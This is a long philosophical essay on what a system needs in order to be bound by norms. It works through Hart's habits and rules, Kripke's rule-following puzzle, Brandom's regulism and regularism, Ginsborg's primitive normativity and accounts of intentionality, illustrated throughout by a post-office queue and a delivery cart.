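# Which mental capacities a system needs to be bound by norms: intentionality, self-consciousness and the recognition of social roles

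## What it means for a norm to bind a system

A norm is a standard by which conduct counts as correct or incorrect, or as required, permitted or forbidden. Traffic laws, table manners, the rules of chess and the duty to keep promises are all norms. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists agree that norms can bind adult humans, but disagree about toddlers, chimpanzees, ants, companies and computer programs. Much of the dispute is about whether a system needs thoughts about the world, awareness of itself or some grasp of social roles before anything it does can count as keeping or breaking a norm.

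A woman walks into a post office, sees five people in line for the counter and stands behind the fifth. A delivery cart rolls in beside her. Its program stops it one metre behind the last body its sensor detects and moves it forward whenever that body does. The woman and the cart both wait, move up with the line and reach the counter after everyone who came before them. Most people would say without hesitation that the woman is following a rule, but they would be less sure about the cart.

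### Patterns, barriers and functions

The rule of the queue is more than the fact that people stand in line. In *On Norms in General* (1963), G. H. von Wright located the difference between norms and laws of nature in what people correct when events don't match the law. A physicist corrects the law when nature departs from it, whereas the authorities try first to correct a citizen who departs from a law of the state. Von Wright rejected the view that the difference is strictness, with laws of nature holding without exception and human rules allowing exceptions. Some laws of nature are only statistical, and an exception to one of those, such as a dry day in the rainy season, is still not a breach.

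Some human behaviour is merely regular too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) gives the example of people taking shelter in a rainstorm. Someone who stays out gets wet but breaks no norm. Similarly, most people brush their teeth in the morning, and they would do so whatever they expected of their neighbours. By contrast, someone who walks straight to the front of a post-office line gives the people waiting a reason to object.

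A norm also differs from a physical constraint. Suppose the post office installed a steel channel so narrow that nobody could overtake. People would reach the counter in perfect order, but nobody would deserve credit for keeping it. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024) in *Normativity*, the force of a norm, unlike physical force, presupposes that one could act otherwise, and it moves people by giving them reasons. Nothing physically holds the cart in its place, and it may well roll to the front if its lens is dirty, but it is unclear whether that would be a violation or only a malfunction.

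Biological function also sets a standard, and a heart that pumps weakly falls short of it. Schmidt and Rakoczy count this as normativity in a broad sense, along with the falsity of beliefs and the frustration of desires. Their narrower sense covers shared or shareable standards that people can enforce and that guide conduct. Fassio, in *How to Distinguish Norms from Values*, notes that norms have addressees, whom they are supposed to guide. Hearts are not addressees on any view. The argument about norm-bearers, the systems that norms bind, concerns the narrower sense, because hearts, pumps and carts would all qualify on the broader one, leaving little to discuss.

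Social norms are related to conventions, moral norms and legal rules. The queue is a social norm, an informal rule of a group. Keeping it is rarely in a person's immediate interest, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) treats as typical of social norms. The woman, for example, would get her parcel sooner by pushing in. On Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, people keep such norms on condition that they expect others to keep them and believe that others expect the same of them. A convention, such as using the sign language that everyone else uses, serves each person's own interest as long as the others follow it. Moral norms are those that people take to hold regardless of what others do. An authority makes and publishes legal rules, usually with a penalty for breaking them. The boundaries between these kinds are loose, and many states have written into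 law what began as a convention about which side of the road to drive on.

### Assessed, held, guided

"Does the rule apply to the cart?" can mean at least three things.

When the postmaster says that the cart has stopped out of line, the postmaster is assessing the cart by the norm, as people assess a clock when they call it slow. A thing can be assessed this way without being under any obligation, and a clock is not accountable for being slow.

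Holding a system to a norm is different because it involves treating the system as answerable. If the woman pushes in, the man she has passed may tell her that there is a queue. He expects her to go back or at least offer an excuse, and the others may grumble or refuse to let her through. If the cart pushes in, he will probably complain to whoever runs it.

A norm guides a system when the system acts as it does because of the norm. For example, a norm guides a woman who goes to the end of a line because newcomers have to go there. If she stops there because the radiator is warm, her conduct fits the norm just as well, but the norm doesn't guide her. Explaining this "because" is a hard problem that Ludwig Wittgenstein made famous.

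Each of these relations can hold without the others. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who obeys the law only to escape its penalties. If he is in the post office with a guard at the door, everyone holds him to the rule and he conforms to it, but the guard guides him and the rule does not. People also often keep a norm when they are anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught, so it guides them with nobody there to hold them to it. Courts in medieval Europe tried and punished farm animals, rodents and insects. Some historians think the trials were mainly a message to the human audience, but on the face of it the courts were holding animals to laws that could not have guided them.

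Being assessed against a norm is not enough to be bound by it, or clocks would be bound by norms. Nor does a norm have to guide someone at the time to bind them. A woman who pushes into a queue is not following the rule against doing so, but it clearly binds her. If norms bound people only while guiding them, nobody could knowingly break one. Anyone who ties binding to guidance must therefore mean a capacity for guidance, so that the woman is bound because she could have gone to the back on the grounds that the rule required it. It is harder to say whether being held to a norm is enough to be bound by it. Perhaps a community can make something subject to norms by treating it as answerable to them. Or perhaps that treatment is appropriate only where the norm already binds, in which case the courts that tried rats were mistaken.

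Many disagreements about which systems norms can bind are about which of these relations matters. Martha Nussbaum argues that people should hold a properly trained dog accountable, to some extent, for biting a child, since such dogs can reliably follow rules of good behaviour. A Kantian would reply that no rule binds the dog, because it cannot ask itself whether it ought to bite. The two could agree about everything the dog does and what its training has achieved, since Nussbaum's conclusion concerns how people may treat the dog, while the Kantian's concerns whether a rule guides the dog in a demanding sense. Distinguishing the relations does not settle every disagreement, because two people who care only about guidance can still differ over which mental capacities it requires.

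### Hart on habits and rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of how a rule differs from a habit in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He compared a group whose members habitually go to the cinema on Saturday nights with one that has a rule that men bare their heads in church. In both groups most people do the same thing, but a man who keeps his hat on in church is criticised, while one who stays at home on Saturday is not. The group regards the criticism as justified and the departure itself as a good reason for it. A habit can also exist without anyone thinking about it or knowing that it is general, whereas a rule exists only if at least some members see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group.

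Hart called this last feature the "internal aspect" of rules. Besides moving the queen in similar ways, chess players have views about how everyone ought to move it. They express these views when they criticise a wrong move, demand that a player take it back, or admit a mistake of their own. Hart distinguished this attitude from a feeling of compulsion. People can accept a rule without feeling compelled to follow it, and a feeling of compulsion is not enough for a rule to exist.

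For Hart, the difference between a habit and a rule matters even when the behaviour is the same, partly because habits cannot give anyone a right. He imagined a king, Rex, whom the population has long obeyed out of habit. When Rex dies, nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying his son, so on the habit theory the son's first order is not law. In real monarchies it usually is, because people have already accepted a rule of succession. Likewise, the woman in the queue has a claim to go before the next arrival as soon as she takes her place, although nobody has yet given way to her.

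According to Scott Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), a person can accept a rule without morally approving of it. A judge may accept the law for the sake of a salary, and other people accept rules out of tradition or a wish to do as others do. Shapiro interprets acceptance as a commitment to conform to the rule, to criticise those who do not, not to criticise others for doing so, and to express the criticism in evaluative words such as "ought" and "wrong". These conditions are modest by the standards of moral philosophy, but they are still demanding for a system such as an ant.

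Later critics denied that rules are practices of any kind. People generally stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road, but it would be odd to call this practice a rule. Another limit of Hart's account matters more for the question of who is a norm-bearer. The account explains when a group has a rule, and only part of the group needs to take the internal view. Hart allowed for a minority who break the rule and refuse to see it as a standard for anyone, and nobody supposes that their refusal releases them from it. The people in the post office accept the rule of the queue, so the rule exists there, but the contrast between habits and rules does not settle whether the rule binds the cart.

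### What a norm-bearer might need

Three proposals recur about the mental capacities a system needs to be bound by norms. The first, from a tradition in the philosophy of mind that goes back to Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century, is that the system must have intentionality, meaning states that are about things, such as a belief that there is a queue and a desire to join it. The second, from the Kantian tradition that Christine Korsgaard represents today, is that it must be self-conscious, able to stand back from its own motives and consider whether to act on them. The third draws on theories of social reality and shared intentionality associated with the philosopher John Searle and the psychologist Michael Tomasello. It is that the system must recognize roles and social functions, so that it understands what it is to be next in line, or to be the clerk, and what each may expect of the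 other. Someone can accept any one of these requirements and reject the others.

Some accounts require none of these mental capacities. Evan Westra, Kristin Andrews and colleagues hold that a social norm is a pattern of conformity that a community maintains through rewards or sanctions, whatever goes on in its members' heads. They are willing to apply this definition even to swarms of Mormon crickets, which march together and eat those that stop. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes, *Norms-like Patterns*, contain an objection to this sort of view. If natural selection or simple reinforcement has produced a pattern, that alone gives nobody a reason to conform, apart from the consequences of not conforming. A cricket that stops marching has a reason to start again, but only because its neighbours may eat it. Here again the two sides are partly describing different relations.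 The crickets' treatment of stragglers resembles holding one another to a norm, while Butterfill's objection is that the pattern lacks the guidance a norm provides.

### Moral agents and objects of moral concern

On the standard conception, a moral agent is someone whom others can hold morally responsible and can praise or blame. Norm-bearers are a wider class, at least in principle, because many norms are not moral. For example, a chess beginner who moves a bishop like a rook breaks a rule but doesn't wrong anyone.

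The converse is less obvious, but animals illustrate it. The *Animal Normativity* entry describes Duane, a wild chimpanzee who beat a female called Lola and threw her from a tree, killing her. The philosopher Mark Rowlands would call an animal like this a "moral subject", meaning that it can act from good or bad motives without being properly praised or blamed. A rat that frees a companion from water because the companion's distress upsets it would be an example with a good motive. But the rat may have no sense that anything is permitted or forbidden. It responds to something that matters morally, which is different from following a norm, so moral subjects are not the same group as norm-bearers either.

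Being an object of moral concern is a separate matter. It means that one's interests count when others decide what to do. The Stoics, Augustine, Aquinas, Descartes and Kant all argued, in some version, that animals are not moral agents and that human beings therefore owe them nothing directly. Peter Singer and Tom Regan rejected this inference, Singer by appealing to sentience and Regan to being the subject of a life, and they seem to be right. A newborn baby cannot keep or break the rule of the queue, yet everyone in the post office ought to care what happens to it. Being bound by a norm does not imply having interests, either. If the customers scolded the cart for pushing in and it responded by going to the back, that would be some evidence that a norm bound it, but not yet evidence that it had any interests to protect.

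## Following a rule and merely fitting it

On a single afternoon the woman and the cart in the post office do the same things, so nobody could tell from their conduct that afternoon which of them was following a rule. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a reason to think that no record of conduct would be long enough to tell, even a year of film showing them both in long queues and short ones. The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned that reason into a puzzle about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

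### Plus and quus

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein described a pupil who is learning to write out series of numbers on command. Told "+2", he writes the even numbers correctly up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012 (recounted in Hannah Ginsborg's *Wittgenstein on Going On*, 2020). His teacher tells him that he should have added two, and he does not understand the complaint. The numbers he wrote up to 1000 fit the rule "add two", but they also fit "add two up to 1000 and four after that".

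In Kripke's version, someone has used the plus sign for years but has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus". In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen defines x quus y as the sum of x and y if both are less than 57, and as 5 otherwise.

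| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 and 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The first three rows are sums like those she has done before, and they fit both functions. Her answer of 125 rules out quus, but not a variant that departs from addition only when one of the numbers reaches 69. If she goes on to add larger numbers, the sceptic can move the threshold again. She also cannot settle the matter by recalling what she had in mind. In a passage Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke points out that she never gave herself an instruction about 68 and 57 in particular, and had only a finite number of examples to go on. If she says she meant to count two heaps together, the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count".

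The same argument applies to queues. Suppose the woman in the post office has never encountered a line of more than thirty people. Her past behavior fits both the rule "go to the back" and the rule "go to the back of lines of up to thirty people and to the front of longer ones".

Kripke's sceptic concludes that nobody means anything. Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, sets out the reasoning in two premises. The first is that if a speaker means addition, some fact about her mental life, her dispositions or her social history makes it so. The second is that no such fact does, and that even an omniscient God could not find one. It follows that she does not mean addition, and the same reasoning applies to everyone else and everything they might mean. Kripke did not endorse this conclusion himself, and one can reject it while accepting the more modest claim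 that a finite record of conduct never settles which rule someone is following. That claim is already a problem for anyone who wants to identify norm-bearers from their behaviour.

### What she would have said

The obvious reply is that she meant plus because she was disposed all along to answer 125, whether or not anyone asked, and that the record leaves out this disposition.

Kripke had three objections to the idea that a person's dispositions determine which rule she is following when she adds. First, her dispositions don't cover every sum, since some numbers are too long for her to take in. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, she is disposed to say 115, but 115 is still the wrong answer to 68 + 57, not the right answer to a different question. Third, we could know exactly what she will say without knowing what she should say.

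Defenders of dispositions answer the first two objections by appealing to ideal conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even though it won't do so in a saturated solution, and she may likewise be disposed to give the sum even when tiredness prevents it. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, grants this but thinks the third objection still stands. Salt that fails to dissolve has made no mistake. The same seems true of the cart with the dirty lens. It has failed to do what it is disposed to do, and nothing so far makes that a mistake.

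### Regulism and regularism

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, argued in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that two tempting theories of norms fail. He also aimed to show that having beliefs at all means being subject to norms, but the two arguments don't depend on that larger claim.

Brandom calls the theory that norms are explicit rules "regulism". Suppose a notice on the post-office wall reads "Join the end of the line". To follow it, a customer has to apply it, and she can do that correctly or incorrectly. She might think it means the end nearest the counter. If all correctness comes from explicit rules, there must be a second rule for applying the first, perhaps that the end is the place furthest from the counter. But the line bends round a pillar, so she needs a third rule for whether to measure in a straight line or along the queue. Every new rule must also be applied correctly, so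 the series of rules never ends. In practice, people apply some rules correctly without consulting another. So some correctness doesn't come from explicit rules, and regulism can't be true of all norms.

Laws face the same difficulty. In a paper in *Social Coordination* (2013), edited by Verhagen, Noriega and colleagues, the computer scientist Rodger Kibble notes that a decree has force only among people who already tend to obey the authority behind it. No ruler can watch everyone all the time, so enforcement takes a group, and that group needs norms of its own. Kibble allows that an artificial society could be different, because its designers can build in whatever the explicit rules leave open. The cart's engineers did this when they decided what it would treat as the last body in line, so if they decided badly, the mistake was theirs and not the cart's.

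Regularism is the theory that norms are regularities in what people do. On this view a mistake is a departure from the regularity, but it is hard to say which regularity. Suppose a man has gone to the back of the line on two hundred visits and goes to the front on the next. He has departed from the pattern "always goes to the back" but conformed to the pattern "goes to the back two hundred times and then to the front". Whatever he does will fit some pattern, so if any pattern will do, he cannot make a mistake. Brandom calls picking a convenient pattern "gerrymandering".

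Kibble finds this argument too sceptical. He argues that members of a society can tell which similarities matter for their purposes, and that only a few of the possible patterns are useful for prediction. If gerrymandered patterns were a serious threat, nobody could learn a concept from examples. He seems right, but his reply only helps with finding the pattern. Suppose everyone agrees that the real pattern is going to the back. The man's visit to the front is then an exception to the pattern, like the dry day in the rainy season, but not yet a breach of a rule.

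A regularist might add punishment to the definition of a norm. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1986 that a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and others often punish them when they don't. Kibble replies that people can also punish rightly or wrongly. Much punishment is also harmless in itself, such as a blast on the horn or the question "Are you sure about that?", and an observer who doesn't know the local norms may not recognise it as punishment. He discusses a simulation from 2010 in which a diner in an unfamiliar country watches other customers to find out whether one has to tip. The program treats a waiter's anger as an unmistakable sign that someone has broken a norm. A real visitor would also have to know whether the waiter was right to be angry, and whether the customer withheld the tip to punish slow service.

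On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein answered the problem by appealing to the community, so that a person counts as meaning addition if her answers agree with other people's. But human beings have together done only a finite number of sums, and some relative of quus with a very high threshold fits all of them. Wright (1984) held that the community does no better in the end than the lone speaker with respect to objective meaning. Brandom objected that assessments are made by a community's members, who often disagree, rather than by the community itself. Deferring to the experts among them relies on the notion of authority, which is already normative.

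### Norms in practice

Brandom himself proposes that the most basic norms are implicit in practice. They exist because people treat one another's conduct as correct or incorrect, which he calls taking up normative attitudes. People can do this without words, as when the man in the queue just steps forward to keep the newcomer out. His response is close to what Hart called the internal aspect of rules, but Brandom wants such attitudes to account for all norms, including those for using words.

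The proposal avoids the regress because people can correct one another without first consulting a rule. It is also supposed to leave room for mistakes, since what people do can differ from what they treat as correct. For example, most drivers on a road may be speeding and still treat speeding as a breach. Treating something as a breach need not mean inflicting harm. Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, reports Brandom's example of the queen's shilling, the coin that sealed a recruit's enlistment in the British army. A man who took it undertook a commitment, and certain officials could then punish him for things that had previously been outside their authority.

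Brandom drew on the earlier American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who had asked how anyone could learn a language if speaking one means following rules. A child who had to grasp the rules first would already need a language to grasp them in. If she only had to conform to them, a parrot that made the right noises by luck would be speaking. Between grasping rules and merely conforming to them, Sellars placed "pattern-governed behaviour". In the 1974 definition that Auerbach quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, such behaviour shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to conform and extinguished the tendency to deviate. No one needs to intend the behaviour to show that pattern.

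A father praises his daughter for saying "green" when she sees a lime and corrects her when she says it of a tomato. He knows the rule for the word and acts on it in teaching her. She doesn't think about the rule, but her speech fits it because her father acts on it. Sellars distinguished rules of action, which someone can obey, from rules of criticism, which concern how something ought to be and can apply even to a clock. The girl's first words are subject to rules of criticism, and when she starts to correct her little brother, she is acting on rules herself.

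Auerbach takes Sellars's main point to be that following a rule does not require intentionality, but the definition of pattern-governed behaviour excludes only an intention to produce the pattern. The girl may well have other thoughts, such as that there is a lime on the table. The definition would also be too broad as a test for rule-following. The cart waits where it does because engineers who knew the rule of the queue adjusted it until it conformed. If it were enough for a norm to shape conduct through a trainer, the cart would be following the rule, and so would any chatbot that had learned good manners from human feedback. Pattern-governed behaviour is better understood as a stage on the way to following rules, and the remaining question is what the girl has acquired when she can follow them.

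### Are attitudes only dispositions?

If she has acquired normative attitudes, a regularist can ask whether these are just further regularities. Marchettoni thinks they are. He imagines traffic in which drivers sound their horns to express disapproval. An observer could list the kinds of conduct that make each driver honk, such as another car trying to overtake. The lists would mention cars, movements and noises but would not contain the word "wrong".

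Brandom had tried to block this move in two ways. First, he pointed out that sanctioning people means doing them good or harm, and that "good" and "harm" are normative words. Marchettoni answers that an observer can pick out a blast on the horn without deciding whether it harms anyone. Second, Brandom pointed to sanctions that change only a person's status, such as the loss of a permission. Marchettoni responds by describing a community in which everyone must do a task from a certain set. People who fail get a task from a second set, then one from a third, and finally an ordinary penalty. Each member has first-order dispositions to do certain tasks and to treat the others in certain ways, and second-order dispositions to revise these when somebody fails. Losing status in this community is just a shift in the neighbours' dispositions. Marchettoni adds that Brandom himself, in a 2011 paper,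 used second-order dispositions to explain acknowledging another's authority.

The best reply builds on a point Kibble takes from the philosopher Joseph Rouse, that people can hold one another to account rightly or wrongly. Suppose one driver honks at a car that cuts in, and another honks at a car that has stopped for a child. The lists include both honks, but they don't mark the second as unjustified. Marchettoni could add that bystanders are disposed to glare at the second driver. But glares can be unfair too, and adding people's dispositions to respond to glares only raises the same question again. The lists might predict every response and still leave out who was in the wrong, which is what the drivers are arguing about.

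Marchettoni comes close to conceding this in his conclusion. His redescription leaves no objective norms for different agents to share, and it removes the puzzle about following rules by removing the rules. This is consistent, but it abandons the distinction between following a rule and fitting it rather than explaining that distinction. For example, a driver who later admits that he shouldn't have sounded his horn would not have been wrong about anything.

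The reply also has a drawback. If every act of holding someone to account is subject to further norms, there is no level at which norms emerge from something simpler, and Kibble worries that one may need to grasp many norms to grasp any. The reply gives a reason to think that talk of dispositions leaves out correctness, but not that the drivers have anything in their heads besides their dispositions. A machine with all the same dispositions, including the second-order ones, might take part in the practice as they do. Marchettoni argues that Brandom's theory implies that someone could, in principle, build such a machine.

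### Going on without a rule

Ginsborg answers Kripke by looking for the missing element in the individual, and she requires surprisingly little of that individual. She imagines a child who can recite numerals well into the hundreds and has picked up counting by twos by listening to others. After reaching 40, the child says "42" without hesitation, and someone asks whether she shouldn't have said "43". She can't cite the rule "add two", and she may not even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", but she is surprised and insists that 42 comes next. Ginsborg thinks we can take this at face value. The child regards 42 as the appropriate thing to say after what she has said so far, and her confidence does not depend on seeing that it conforms to a rule. Ginsborg calls this "primitive normativity". Similarly, a child who hasn't yet mastered the word "green" may put a green spoon in a box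 of green things with a sense that it belongs there.

A parrot can also learn to say "green" at the right moments. Ginsborg is willing to explain the parrot's performance and the child's in the same way, by training and an inborn tendency to generalise from it in one direction rather than another. The child also has a sense of appropriateness, which the parrot, as Ginsborg describes it, lacks, but this sense doesn't cause her to say "42".

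Ginsborg argues for this extra element because the alternatives make learning hard to understand. If the child already had an unspoken grasp of "add two", she could not have gained it by practising counting. If she had only what the parrot has, it would be unclear why more practice should ever give her the rule. A sense that certain things belong together would explain how practice helps her learn it. Ginsborg admits that this doesn't definitively rule out either alternative.

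Ginsborg then uses the idea against Kripke's sceptic, who assumes that one can be confident of 125 only by knowing that one meant addition before. She replies that 125 is the appropriate continuation of the earlier answers, whatever one meant by them. On her account, to mean addition is to be disposed to give the sum and, each time, to take that answer as appropriate. A person can therefore make a kind of mistake that salt cannot, as when someone forgets to carry, says 115, and so does not give the answer she is disposed to regard as appropriate.

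It is doubtful that this defeats the sceptic. An abnormal child might feel just as strongly that 43 comes after 40, and Ginsborg can only reply that our conviction in favour of 42 outweighs the thought that the two children are on a par. Miller also objects that people remember only a fragment of their past uses of "plus", and that no two people's histories are alike, though all of them ought to answer 125. Real histories also contain slips. If the child once counted 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 and so on up to 40, it is no longer obvious that 42 fits what she has said. Discounting the 15 as an error seems to require knowing which rule she was following. In *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, Miller argues that Ginsborg's view collapses either into plain dispositionalism or into the view that meaning cannot be reduced to anything else.

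The point about slips looks like a serious problem for Ginsborg's answer to Kripke, but a much less serious one for her description of the child. A child can have the sense that 42 comes next even if she has forgotten her past counting or made mistakes in it. The description matters more than the answer to the sceptic when the question is what a system needs to be bound by norms.

### How much of a mind this takes

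Even if following a norm takes more than fitting it, the arguments from quus and the regress don't support the conclusion that only a sophisticated thinker can do it. The regress is in fact a problem for the most intellectual account of rule-following, on which a person must think of the rule and judge that her act falls under it. That judgment is itself correct or incorrect, so if all correctness worked this way, she would need another rule for making it. So at least some rule-following must be less reflective.

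Laura Danón (2019), in a paper also called *Animal Normativity*, explains how much less Ginsborg's child needs than the reflective model requires. On the reflective model, the child would have to represent the norm, accept it as legitimate, recognise her act as the one it prescribes and perform it for that reason. On Ginsborg's model, she has to represent, at most, what she did before and whether her present response is appropriate. She doesn't need a general thought about how one should act, or the ability to work out what would be right in future or hypothetical situations.

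The cart may lack even this, since nothing in its program amounts to taking its place in the line to be the right one. Ginsborg also acknowledges that her account presupposes a capacity to think of a response as appropriate, which she does not explain in simpler terms. The child's thought that 42 fits is about what she has just said, so primitive normativity requires intentionality, though not a prior grasp of rules.

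## Intentionality: beliefs, desires and perceptions about a norm

Intentionality is the capacity to be in states that are about something. The word is misleading, because intending to do something is only one such state. Fearing a dog, remembering a holiday and seeing a queue are others.

Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. He wrote of the "intentional inexistence" of an object, meaning that the object exists in the thought whether or not it exists anywhere else. A child can fear a ghost, for example, although there are no ghosts. Brentano held that all mental phenomena have this feature and that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998) defines intentionality more plainly as the directedness of the mind upon something.

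Textor argues in *Brentano's Empiricism and the Philosophy of Intentionality* that Brentano was advising readers how to notice, by introspection, what is distinctive about mental phenomena, rather than defining the mental, as philosophers usually read him. If so, Brentano never offered a test for telling from the outside whether a delivery cart has mental states, and anyone who wants one has to look to later writers.

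### Beliefs, desires and the world

Beliefs and desires are both about things, but they relate to the world differently. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated a difference of this kind in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his list. If the man's own list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine, changing the list would not fix the mistake, because the mistake is in what he bought.

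Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. Someone whose belief doesn't match the world should change the belief, which is like the detective's list, whereas someone whose desire doesn't match the world has a reason to change the world, because a desire is like the shopping list. Perceptions have the same direction of fit as beliefs, although people can't revise them at will. Von Wright's contrast between norms and laws of nature is similar.

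A person can therefore have different kinds of mental states about a norm. An anthropologist may believe that a village forbids whistling after dark. This belief can be true or false, but it doesn't stop her from whistling when she gets home. For the norm to guide her in the village, she also needs a desire or similar state, such as the goal of avoiding whistling because the village forbids it.

Perhaps a single state can describe a situation and direct action at the same time. The philosopher Ruth Millikan called such states "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, gives "Fly from danger" as an example, and notes that Millikan thought people's inner representations of social roles could have both descriptive and directive content.

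### The argument from error

A visitor enters the post office, sees five people standing one behind another along the wall, and joins the end of the line. They are actually waiting for a bus and have come in out of the rain. The visitor mistook the situation for one that the rule of the queue covers, but she didn't break the rule, and her eyesight isn't at fault.

Cases like hers suggest an argument that guidance by a norm requires intentionality:

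1. To be guided by a norm, a system must take its situation to be of the kind that the norm covers.
2. It can be wrong about this.
3. Only a state with content, one that presents things as being a certain way, can be wrong in this sense.
4. So a system that a norm guides has states with content, which is to say that it has intentionality.

Most norms apply only under certain conditions, and for these the claim that the system must take its situation to be of some kind seems right. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, observed that a law against dumping garbage in public places assumes that agents can identify garbage and public places. Even a norm without exceptions, such as "never lie", can guide someone only if she can tell whether what she is about to say is false.

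Habit is a harder case, because an experienced driver stops at a red light without thinking about the law. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, accepts that such obedience can be a simple response to a stimulus, but regards it as a shortcut that usually replaces an earlier process of belief and decision and that the driver can still undo. If an ambulance comes up behind her with its siren on, she may remember that the law forbids crossing on red and decide to cross anyway. Even when she isn't thinking about the law, she sees that the light is red. So the claim holds if "taking" a situation to be of some kind includes merely perceiving it that way, but it would be false if "taking" required a conscious judgment.

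The claim that the system can be wrong is slightly too strong. An omniscient customer would never mistake people sheltering from the rain for a queue, but she could surely follow the rule of the queue. The argument only requires the system to have beliefs that are either true or false, such as her belief that there is a queue.

The main difficulty is the step from error to content, because plenty of things go wrong without representing anything, such as a heart that pumps weakly. Suppose somebody leaves a coat stand at the end of the line and the cart stops behind it. The cart may have mistaken the coat stand for a customer, in which case it has a state with content and passes the test. But its sensor may respond to anything tall and narrow, in which case the cart has made no mistake.

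Fred Dretske discussed a natural example in *Misrepresentation* (1986). Some bacteria in the northern hemisphere contain tiny magnets that make them swim towards magnetic north. This takes them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is poisonous to them. A bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere swims up towards the surface and dies. We could describe its magnet as misrepresenting where the safe water is, or as correctly tracking magnetic north in a place where following it is fatal. Dretske thought that nothing about such a simple creature settles which description is right. A system with several ways of detecting the same thing, and the ability to learn new ones, would give us better grounds for choosing.

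We can probably accept that only states with content can be mistaken in the way the visitor is, but largely because much of what philosophers mean by "content" is that a state can be mistaken in this way. To decide whether the cart has any content, we need a theory of when responding to the wrong thing counts as a mistake.

The argument also shows that a system needs a state about queues to be wrong about whether there is one, but not that it needs a state about the rule. People do have states about rules, since they get the rules wrong too. Gonzalez-Cabrera gives the example of the Hadza of northern Tanzania, among whom only epeme men, those able to hunt big game, may eat certain cuts of meat. An outsider might overestimate how severely the Hadza treat violations, and so misrepresent their norm. A Hadza hunter might think that everyone else must avoid the meat because it would make them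 ill, and so be wrong about what makes the norm a good one. A system that had states only about hunters and meat could not make either mistake.

### How a norm can work through a mind

Castelfranchi and his colleague Rosaria Conte held that norms require mental states about norms. Conte and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Mental Path of Norms*, treat a norm as having two sides, one in people's minds and one outside them. Castelfranchi later described how the outer side comes to affect what a person does.

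Suppose a man reaches a tram stop where a notice states that passengers must carry a valid ticket. He has to recognise the notice as a norm rather than an advertisement or advice, which includes acknowledging that the tram company has the authority to issue it. Next he has to believe that the norm applies to him. It does, because he is about to be a passenger, whereas a driver starting her shift could rightly ignore the same notice. He then forms the goal of having a ticket because the norm requires one.

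At this point the man has a goal but hasn't decided to pursue it. The tram is coming, there are people at the ticket machine, and he will be late if he waits. He may consider how likely he is to meet an inspector, how ashamed he would be, and how much he cares about respecting the rule. If he boards without a ticket, he violates the norm, but he has still taken it into account. He can also decide to comply and fail, for example if the machine prints yesterday's date on his ticket and he doesn't notice.

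This account can distinguish violations that look the same. Four people might ride the tram without tickets, one because he mistook the notice for an advertisement, one because she thought students were exempt, one because the machine was broken, and one because he preferred to risk the fine. An observer who recorded only who had a ticket would group them together, but an inspector who heard their reasons might treat each differently.

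Forming a goal because of a norm is a special case of what Castelfranchi calls "goal-adoption", in which someone comes to have a goal because he believes that somebody else has it. A shopkeeper does this for money and a friend does it out of affection. Norms also involve what Castelfranchi calls "adhesion", in which someone adopts the goal partly because he knows that others want him to adopt it. A passenger who pays his fare partly for this reason also understands that others want any passenger to pay, so he may be indignant when he sees someone riding free.

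Castelfranchi goes further and holds that norms prescribe a state of mind as well as an action. He imagines a pregnant woman on a bus who thinks she has a right to another passenger's seat. If the passenger gets up because the bus has reached his stop, out of pity, or for two dollars, she can sit down, but he hasn't acknowledged her right. His motive matters because she owes him gratitude for a kindness but not for something she was entitled to.

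In Castelfranchi's view, people should ideally obey out of respect for the norm and its authority, and obedience from fear of a penalty is only "sub-ideal". This is convincing for rights but less so for tram tickets, since a passenger who buys a ticket solely to avoid a fine seems to have done everything the tram company's rule requires. Hart's followers also allow that people can accept a rule for the sake of a salary. It is better to separate the claim about motives from the claim that a norm guides people through recognition, belief, goals and decisions, because the second claim doesn't depend on the first.

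A person can follow the path without understanding what the norm is for. Castelfranchi describes a child who brushes his teeth because his mother insists on it. She wants to prevent decay, which he has never heard of, and he wants to obey her and make her happy. Castelfranchi thinks that adult citizens, too, often know what a law requires of them without knowing its purpose. He also thinks people can follow the path in the other direction, starting from imitation or reinforcement and only later coming to think of what they do as required, as Sellars's girl does with the word "green".

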